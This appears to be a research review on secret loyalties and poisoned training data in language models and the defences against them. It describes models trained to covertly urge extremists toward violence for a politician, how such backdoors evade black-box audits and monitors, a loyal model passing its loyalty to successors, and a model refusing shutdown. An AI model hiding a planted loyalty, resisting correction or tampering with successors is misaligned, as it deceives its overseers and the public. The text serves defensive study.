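If an attacker instils a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months of ordinary training may remove it. Banerjee argues that the attacker would therefore have to make the model resist correction, for example by training it to behave well whenever it detects signs of an attempt to remove the loyalty. Instilling the loyalty at the very end of training would avoid this problem only until the next update, and developers now update models repeatedly after release.

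The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive further training. In experiments with "sleeper agents", covered in a later section, some backdoors persisted through safety training, but Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor with a small number of examples that targeted it directly. Neither result involved a model protecting a goal on its own initiative.

A loyalty might also turn into something its creator didn't intend. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader on a few subjects, but gets one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which would be much easier to notice. Banerjee doesn't expect this risk to stop attackers, because the loyalties in two recent experiments stayed within their intended limits. One of those experiments is also the most direct test of whether auditors can find a secret loyalty.

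### Can auditors find it?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) made three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, secretly loyal to a politician they don't name. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

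The loyalty activated in about 70% of suitable conversations at all three model sizes. It activated in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the activating condition, and in at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit. In another version of the 7-billion-weight model, the loyalty activated for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations. Most of these involved politicians from a similar political camp, which gives some support to Banerjee's worry about loyalties spreading.

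The researchers then tested the models through their answers alone, using five techniques with prepared prompts. These included asking about the loyalty directly and letting a model write both sides of a conversation. The researchers repeated the tests with auditors who knew progressively more.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
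| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| The same, plus the principal but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 answers from the three main models revealed anything. Once the auditors knew the principal's identity, 21 of 450 answers did, or just under 5%. Direct questions worked best, succeeding 10% to 17% of the time.

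Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, couldn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals at any of these levels. When given both the principal and the condition, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the smallest original model, which had no loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. A model may go along with an extreme prompt without being loyal, so an auditor needs a comparison. Using their prepared prompts with full knowledge, the researchers got loyal responses from the 7-billion-weight model 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians.

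These results are bad news for anyone who relies on questioning a finished model, but the loyalty was far from strategic. The models responded to one kind of conversation with one kind of encouragement, and didn't have to choose a plan or judge the risk of discovery. Even so, the loyalty was much harder to instil than a fixed-trigger backdoor, which worked every time in the same model after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 examples to reach 70%. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether anyone can build the broader kinds with current methods.

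A broader loyalty might be easier to find, because it would affect more of the model's behaviour. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's findings make that doubtful for narrow loyalties, which are dormant almost all the time, but provide little evidence about broad ones. A model capable of a broad loyalty might also recognise a test and behave well during it, in which case the loyalty's breadth would no longer help auditors find it.

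### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, randomly sampled 100 from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each was on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
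| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The researchers point out that a single flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation. The counts are very small but allow a rough estimate. The three samples together would have contained about 22 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones. If those rates held for a million conversations of which 0.01% were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. Investigators could still find the attack, but they would have to read many harmless conversations to do so.

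The poisoned conversations were also easy to screen for, because they openly encouraged extreme acts. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could use data that looks harmless, as in the work on subliminal learning. The loyalty activated in 56% to 65% of suitable conversations across the three mixtures, so adding ordinary data didn't remove it. But the researchers kept the number of poisoned examples roughly constant and didn't test the effect of inserting only a few.

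### Passing the loyalty on

If the fifth premise holds, a single corrupted model could become a lasting danger. If AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, a loyal model could tamper with its successor's training, and the successor could do the same, without any further action by the original attacker. Banerjee expects that a loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well until it can do this, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

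Some of what a model would need to pass a secret loyalty to later models already exists. Developers use models to write training data and code, and experiments on subliminal learning showed that traits can pass between models that share a base model. But researchers arranged the transfer in those experiments. A model acting by itself would have to plan over a long period, get its changes past other people and systems, and preserve the principal's goal through each generation. Copying errors could accumulate, and the first attacker's training could also produce the wrong loyalty.

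Even if models can't do this yet, they may be able to soon. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Forethought is studying defences now because, it says, companies need time to develop them and build the necessary records before the attack becomes possible.

### Advantages for the defender

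Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires unwanted goals without anyone intending it. A secret loyalty has an attacker, whom a company can dismiss or the authorities can prosecute. Banerjee also suggests that defenders may be able to copy the attacker's method, study the models it produces and learn what signs to look for.

The list of likely principals for a secret loyalty is fairly short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider. But an auditor also has to guess which conditions activate the loyalty. With 100 possible conditions and 20 test conversations for each pairing of principal and condition, testing 25 principals would require 50,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 would require 4 million. Lamerton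 and Roger consider such a brute-force search too expensive for even a moderately broad list, and it would still miss any condition nobody had thought of.

Another defence is to have models from different companies check one another's work, since an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted all of them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers for this reason. This defence would stop working if one company's models became too advanced for rival models to check, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not. Monitoring programs need protection too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for dangerous content.

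### Safeguards against insiders

Security measures can stop an insider from giving a model a secret loyalty in the first place. The simplest is to limit who can change training data, filters and model weights. Many technology companies add two-party control, which Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends for every system used to develop and run advanced models. Under this arrangement, no employee has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague to grant it for a limited time. This prevents one dishonest employee from acting alone, but it is much weaker if the colleague reports to the person asking.

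Tamper-evident logs record who changed what, in storage where no one can rewrite earlier entries. They help investigators trace an attack, which may discourage people from trying, but they don't prevent one. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend planting known bad examples in the data to check that the filters still catch them. If the examples get through, someone may have sabotaged the filters.

To detect a swapped model, a company can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it has approved and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. This check cannot detect a loyalty that was already in the approved weights. It is also much harder to apply during training, because the weights change constantly and so there is no fixed version to compare them with. A company could save everything at each training step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage.

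These measures all slow researchers down, and some have other drawbacks. Keeping the details of data filters secret from most staff makes the filters harder to evade, but it gives a few people more power and may make the filters worse, because fewer people can improve them.

Forethought's research note groups the main measures into three plans:

| | Audits of the finished model | Protection against swaps | Tamper-proof records of all training data |
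|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Plan B** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Plan C** | Yes | No | No |

According to the note, the leading companies were probably at Plan C, where machine-learning research can do little to improve security because an attacker can swap the model after the audit. The note therefore suggests spending only about 5% of additional research effort on Plan C, mostly on demonstrations that might persuade companies to move on. It suggests 55% for Plan B, because companies may have nothing better if very capable AI arrives within a few years, and 40% for Plan A. Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run.

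The proposed research is a contest in which one team tries to train hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to detect or remove it. One proposed experiment would test whether defenders can remove a loyalty triggered by a password they don't know. They could train ten passwords of their own into the model, train them out again, and check whether the attacker's password also stops working. The note doesn't report a result for this experiment.

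### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets dated goals that would address several of these weaknesses. By January 2027 the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI systems haven't manipulated training. The target for a broader set of security improvements is July 2027, some months after the earliest date on which Anthropic thinks AI could automate research.

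Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) justifies this check on the grounds that sophisticated attackers might alter a model after training to serve their own ends. The prototype runs on the company's live service, and related checks on internal traffic have caught one harmless fault. If the company extends the prototype to all important uses, it would provide much of the protection against swaps that separates Plan B from Plan C.

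Anthropic has been less consistent about reviewing its training data. It set up a process to check a sample of post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. That could mean the data was clean, or that the reviewing model couldn't recognise a problem. Planting bad examples, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for filters, would help distinguish the two. A routine check may deter insiders even if it never finds anything.

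Models that a company uses only internally need particular attention because they are the most likely to help build successors. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. A goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026 also allowed it to put a new model into temporary internal use before completing the model's audit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before such use becomes widespread.

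Commitments that restrain a company's own leaders are the hardest to make. The same index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. This protection works only if someone outside the chief executive's control can see the records and act on them. Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees, so they can at least check whether the company is keeping its promises. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators working inside AI companies.

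## Tracing where training data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to it since. A good record could expose a swapped file, a batch of documents that an employee slipped in, or a website that grew from a few pages to thousands within a year. Most training text has very little provenance. A web crawl saves each page's address and the date of the visit, but not who wrote the text or whether they copied it from elsewhere.

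A full record would support four claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file has not changed | Cryptographic hash | Whether the original was sound |
| A particular publisher issued it | Digital signature, content credential | Whether the publisher wrote it, and whether it is true |
| The developer processed it as described | Signed manifest, datasheet | Why the developer chose those filters |
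| The developer trained the model on it, and on nothing undeclared | Proof of training data | What the model learned from it |

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits, and changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer who stores each document's hash when collecting it can compute the hash again before training, and a mismatch means something changed in between. Some image datasets now use this defence against altered downloads.

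A hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace it along with the file. To address this, the publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the digital signature with the matching public key. The signature ties the file to whoever holds the secret key, so its reliability depends on the evidence about who that is and whether they have kept the key safe.

A manifest lists the files in a dataset with their hashes. If each processing program also records its version, its settings, and the hashes of its input and output, the manifests form a chain from the crawl to the training run. An auditor with the files can then rerun any step and compare results. Documents that appear only after a filter must have come from somewhere else, so an auditor could detect poisoned documents that an insider added between two steps. The chain would also show what the filters removed, which matters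 because leaving out one side's newspapers can slant a corpus as much as adding the other side's. However, an insider who controls the keys used to sign the manifests could forge the whole chain.

The 2018 paper *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a standard set of questions about who made a dataset, who paid for it, and how it was collected and cleaned. The answers describe the dataset, which a hash does not do. The funding question is the most relevant to ideological capture, but it is also the one someone with a hidden purpose would lie about.

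Even honest dataset makers keep poor records. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that on popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and error rates were above 50%. If dataset makers lose track of licences, which have legal consequences, their records of authorship are probably no better. In 2024 the group examined 14,000 web domains and found that, within a year, sites had fully closed off more than 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one widely used corpus. An audit like this can show which sources are leaving a corpus, such as the independent broadcasters that block AI crawlers.

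### Content credentials and page histories

Content credentials are signed records attached to a photograph, video or document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, maintains the technical standard. A camera or editing program records what made the file and any later edits, adds a hash of the content and signs the result. Anyone who receives the file can check that the record belongs to it and that nobody has altered either. The coalition's principles deliberately exclude judgements about whether the content is true.

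Credentials currently do little to show where text came from. Few web pages have them, extraction software keeps only the words, and credentials are lost when someone copies a paragraph to another page. A missing credential is therefore not a sign of fraud. A developer could check credentials during the crawl and save the results in the manifest. This would help distinguish a newspaper's real articles from those on a cloned site, such as the ones Russia's Doppelgänger campaign has used.

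Archives such as Common Crawl offer another kind of evidence for ordinary pages because they hold copies of the same page made months apart. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing these copies and treating user-submitted text that appeared between two crawls as higher risk. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, but they tested neither idea. Comparing copies would flag a planted comment along with every honest comment from the same months, so a developer could only use it to decide what to check more closely.

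Comparing copies probably works better for whole sites. DFRLab used such a comparison to show how fast one Pravda network site had grown. But a state newspaper that has followed the government's line for fifty years would show no change.

### Proof of training data

A developer could keep a spotless dataset on one disk and train the model on another. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a trainer convinces an outside verifier which data produced a particular set of weights. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data in order, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier relies on cheaper checks:

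1. The trainer must hash every document, combine the hashes into one number, and use it to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would give a completely different order. A trainer therefore can't finish a run and then search for an innocent dataset that would explain the result.
2. The verifier looks for fresh memories. Models predict text unusually well just after training on it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the verifier computes

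   memorisation of d = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

   for a sample of documents, and checks that the score peaks at the checkpoint right after each document's supposed turn.
3. The verifier retrains a few suspicious or randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints and compares the weights.

The first two checks took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training when they used a 1% sample of the documents. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the researchers could detect transcripts spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and claims that overstated how much data the trainer had used.

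Verification is weakest against undeclared data. A verifier can't test whether a model has memorized a document the verifier has never seen, and retraining reveals the addition only if the verifier retrains the part of the run where it was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts.

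*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) closes much of this gap by recording every update to the weights. For each update, a program running beside the training code fingerprints the data and the weights before and after, signs the fingerprints, and links the record to the previous one. It then replays a random 1% of the updates. The fingerprint of the weights after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a trainer can't insert an extra update between them. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, this method lengthened training by at most 19%. It almost always caught text added in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning.

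Those tests spread the added text evenly through training. If undeclared text affects k updates, and replaying a bad update always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If 250 poisoned documents are spread across 250 different updates, a verifier that replays a random 1% of updates has a 92% chance of replaying at least one poisoned update. If an attacker packed the documents into ten updates, the chance would fall below 10%, though a backdoor learned in so few updates might not last. The verifier could replay more updates, but this would take more compute.

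The recording program also runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't tamper with it. Zero-knowledge proofs could make that assumption unnecessary. They let someone prove that a computation took place without revealing its inputs, so a company could prove what it trained on while keeping the data secret. But Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow, citing a system that takes almost a second per update for a model of only 10 million weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also describes training as substantially harder to prove than generating a single answer. *ZKPROV* (2025) reduces the work by tying a finished model to an authenticated dataset without proving every training step.

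Even a perfect proof covers only the dataset that the trainer declares. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges that dataset. A proof would expose a company that trained its model on 40,000 invented documents without declaring them, but the company could avoid this by including them in the declared dataset and letting nobody read it.

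Outsiders without a transcript must rely on membership tests, which are meant to infer from a model's behaviour whether it learned from a given text. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), statistical arguments show that these tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a model did so, especially if the model is large.

### Matching an answer to its sources

An investigator who notices a suspicious answer needs to trace it back to the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. The tool works for OLMo, a family of open models. The largest model it covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

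The tool is fast because of its index, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that follows. To look up a phrase, the tool repeatedly halves the list, which takes only about 42 steps even with 4.6 trillion entries. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that occur in the corpus, keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The steps before ranking take about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

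Searching training data for phrases from a model's answer would work well for finding slogans or press releases in an ideologically captured corpus. An auditor could enter a model's answer about a disputed border and find that every document with the same phrase repeats one news agency. Waight and colleagues had to infer such links for commercial models because they couldn't search those models' training data.

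Text matching misses ideas the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found OLMoTrace ineffective on code passages longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables, because every new name breaks the match. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The same phrase may appear in thousands of other documents.

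### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would have changed if the developer had left a certain document out of training. Retraining the model once for each document is impractical, so the method estimates the result from the finished model.

Assume that training has moved the weights to a point where small changes can't reduce the total loss any further. Let g(z) be the gradient for document z, a list of numbers showing how the loss on z changes as each weight changes, and let g(q) be the same for the answer q. Removing z from a corpus of N documents removes its pull, and the weights settle in a slightly different place. They shift by about H⁻¹g(z)/N, where H, called the Hessian, describes how firmly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place in each direction. The loss on the answer then changes by about

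influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) / N

A large positive value means the answer would have been less likely without the document. Roughly, a document influences an answer when training on either one would move the weights in the same direction, and the other documents only weakly constrain the weights in that direction.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Researchers therefore approximate it. They also compress the gradients, because they need one for every document they consider. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used such shortcuts in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to apply the method to models of up to 52 billion weights, though they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

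In one test answer, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the training texts that most influenced the answer merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. That fits the evidence that models learn how an AI behaves from stories about AI. But the influence was spread over many texts, so an investigator shouldn't expect to find a single document responsible for a model's outlook.

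Later work covers more data. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the full 160-billion-token pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer when it trained on them again. Many of the passages found by the influence method only mentioned related names and didn't state the fact. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, applied their method to a model with 70 billion weights and used up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method, but they searched 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and no pretraining text.

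Being able to run these methods at larger scale doesn't show that they are accurate. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. On average the methods favoured relevant text. But at most 35% of the top ten results for a fact were sentences that linked the two things the fact connects, and at most 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. Most of the other results mentioned just one of the two. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%, so many of its correct answers didn't depend on them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead people to blame the wrong data.

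*MAGIC* (2025) is a more exact method that works backwards through every step of the training run. It predicts the effect of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly, while earlier methods' predictions often correlate below 0.4 with the real results. It is less accurate when 20% of the data is removed. It also needs a separate pass through the whole run for every answer studied, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026).

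Attribution is more practical for fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. They also tested a simplified method on emergent misalignment, comparing the gradients of insecure and secure coding examples with those of the harmful answers that the altered models later gave. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in one model but only 60.4% in another (chance would be 50% in both). The code contained nothing that a content filter could have connected with the harmful answers.

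Results for backdoors vary even more. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tried to pick out the poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples. Gradient methods did badly, while a method that traced the model's internal representations was almost 100% precise. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), one gradient method's score on backdoor data ranged from 0.44, worse than chance, to 0.73, depending on how the researchers defined the behaviour they wanted to explain. Tracing also needs an example of the bad behaviour, and investigators may never see one if the model has a hidden trigger or secret loyalty.

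*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. An accusation of ideological capture would be much more convincing if the investigator named the method in advance and then retrained a model without the suspect documents.

### What developers must disclose

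The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. The official template requires the main public datasets, the dates of crawling, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected, though small companies can list fewer domains. An investigator could search the listed domains for state broadcasters or the Pravda network's sites. But the summary would not show what those sites contributed on any subject, and state wording copied by another site would be counted under that site's domain.

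The Act deals with poisoning separately, in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to include suitable measures against the manipulation of training data. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, to as late as December 2027 for uses like these. The article doesn't require companies to publish what they find, so a regulator might learn of a poisoned corpus without the public learning of it. A general chatbot also doesn't count as high-risk just because many people use it.

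California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, covering the sources or owners, any cleaning, when the data was collected and the use of synthetic data. Such a summary could reveal that a company had trained a model on machine-written documents, but probably not what the documents claimed. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

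Disclosure also creates a security risk. Graf and colleagues note that attackers can study the sources and filters of fully open models and tailor their material to them. A regulator or auditor with confidential access could examine details that would be risky to publish.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommended checking the hashes of AI data, signing changes to datasets, and tracking provenance in a log that nobody can rewrite. A developer who followed this advice could find out when a poisoned file arrived and who supplied it. The advice is voluntary, though, and outsiders would learn of the file only if the developer told them.

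### Genuine records of a false story

Genuine provenance records don't show whether an article is true or whether its publisher meant to deceive. Suppose police fire on a crowd of protesters, and a government news agency reports that the protest ended peacefully. The agency signs the article, and a crawler collects it, checks the signature and stores a hash. The developer records which filters the article passed in a manifest and lists the agency's website in a public summary, and a proof of training data confirms that the model learned from the article. When a user asks about the protest, the model answers that it ended peacefully, and text matching traces the answer to the agency. The records would look the same if the reporter had made an honest mistake.

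If a football site reprints the agency's article, the reprint's record is also genuine, but it names the football site as the source. This is a common problem, since only 12% of the documents matching Chinese state wording came from known government or news sites. A witness who posts a true account anonymously may have no credentials, so a filter that accepted only signed text would keep the agency's version and discard the witness's.

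Provenance can still help the developer count sources properly. If 300 pages repeat the agency's wording, comparing their text would show that they are copies, and the developer could treat them as one government's account rather than 300 independent reports. To decide how much weight that account deserves, someone has to find out what happened at the protest from people the agency doesn't control.

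## Filtering and rebalancing training data

Developers curate training data by choosing, removing, rewriting and weighting it, because knowing where a document came from doesn't settle whether a model should learn from it. The main methods rely on different properties of the data, so the problems they miss also differ.

| Method | How it works | What it can catch or weaken | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
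| Source blocklist | Drops every page from listed sites | Known propaganda outlets | New sites, and copies on other sites |
| Deduplication | Drops repeated passages | Mass copying | Reworded or translated copies |
| Quality classifier | Scores how closely a page resembles good writing | Spam and gibberish | Well-written falsehoods |
| Outlier detection | Compares documents to find odd groups | Repeated triggers, strange pairings | Poison that resembles ordinary text |
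| AI judge | A language model rates each document | Open hostility, obvious slant | A slant spread thinly over many documents |
| Fact-checking | Compares claims with a trusted database | False claims on well-documented subjects | Opinions, omissions, recent events |
| Rewriting | A language model paraphrases each document | Triggers and odd wording | Anything carried by the meaning |
| Counterweight text | Adds documents that favour another view | Slanted opinions | Backdoors with a unique trigger |

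### Filtering Russian propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* describes these methods at work in a model with 30 billion weights, which the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. The team started from public collections of web text and examined the 300 most common sites in each language. It then filtered the text in several steps:

1. It dropped blocklisted sites, pornography, and addresses with more than four subdomains, which usually belong to spam.
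2. It removed repeated lines and paragraphs. A paragraph counted as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences had already appeared, and a document did if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates. There was too much English text for this, so the team relied on the deduplication that the collections' makers had already done.
3. It applied simple quality rules, such as dropping documents with fewer than 50 words or with more than 11% digits.

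To filter out propaganda, the team first blocked sites that European authorities restrict for spreading it, citing the work of Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the team sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics using a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. It then removed every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents.

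The blocklist removes documents by publisher and the topic filter removes them by subject, regardless of whether they are true. The topic filter could easily remove an exiled newspaper's report from Ukraine or a Russian historian's account of Stalin's camps along with the propaganda. The published benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, so they can't show whether the model's knowledge of Russia became more accurate or only less detailed. The topic filter also covered only Russian-language text, while the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages.

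The regulator, a public authority, publishes its list of restricted sites, so a critic can dispute an entry. Tilde's own staff chose the four subjects and disclosed the choice, which makes it open curation in the sense used earlier, and nobody has to use their model. But the same procedure could serve any cause. A Russian developer could run it with the opposite blocklist and remove every topic that mentions Ukrainian independence.

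### Filtering and knowledge

Removing documents matters only if the model then fails to learn their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons, using harmless stand-in questions. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant text. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

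The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't show the possible answers side by side. Their other abilities were not noticeably worse. They also resisted relearning during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Filters can also remove single words instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, again as a stand-in for something dangerous. An unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the training compute to match their largest document-filtered model on medical text, and only about 1/7,000 to match their largest token-filtered model. Filtering became more effective as the models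 grew. Token filtering might also remove a planted comment while keeping the rest of a useful page, although they didn't test that.

These results are as useful to a censor as to a defender. If a government removed every account of a massacre from a training corpus, later training probably would not easily fill the gap, but retrieval would. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A censored model could therefore still answer questions about the massacre if given an account of it, and a model trained without propaganda could still repeat propaganda from a web page.

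### Checking claims and comparing documents

Fact-checking is most practical in fields such as medicine, where experts have recorded much of their knowledge in databases. Alber and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of medical misinformation in training data made a model's answers more harmful, even though it still did well on common benchmarks. They proposed breaking a model's answers into simple claims, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease, and checking these against a database of accepted medical relationships. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases, as one of several safeguards.

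A developer could run the same check on documents before training. But a claim missing from the database may be new rather than false, and politics has no equivalent database that all sides accept. A collection of true statements about only one party's failures would also pass the check.

Outlier detection compares documents with one another, so it needs no list of facts. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied it to images paired with text. They reasoned that an attacker can make each poisoned pair look normal, but that the pairs must still push the model in the same direction, so they probably have something in common. One of the method's six measures checks whether an image's caption resembles the captions of the most similar images. Another looks for phrases that recur across the dataset. The method removes examples that rank as suspicious on several measures.

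The method removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones across 19 attack set-ups. In 13 of them, training on the remaining data reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less. The method failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it also removed data from datasets that contained no poison. Because it depends on comparing two kinds of material, these results are weak evidence that it would work on text alone.

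### Ten million false alarms

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A very good detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10,000,000 harmless documents

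Only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. A full-time reader who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about 80 years to check them all. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in four million.

Ten million flagged documents are too many to investigate, but a developer could delete them all. Losing 1% of a corpus does little harm, since O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of theirs without a noticeable effect. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. An attacker would need to get about 25,000 poisoned documents into the corpus for 250 to remain after filtering.

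This plan has two weaknesses. Developers can measure a detector's recall, the share of poison it catches, only on attacks they already know, so the 99% figure may not hold for new ones. The 1% of harmless documents the detector flags will also be skewed by topic. A detector for political manipulation will mostly flag political writing, and deleting ten million pages about elections and wars could slant a model more than the 250 poisoned documents would have.

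A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If the two were equally good and their errors were unrelated, requiring both to flag a document would leave about 100,000 false alarms and catch 245 poisoned documents. But two language models trained on similar text are likely to share many of their errors.

### Judging one document at a time

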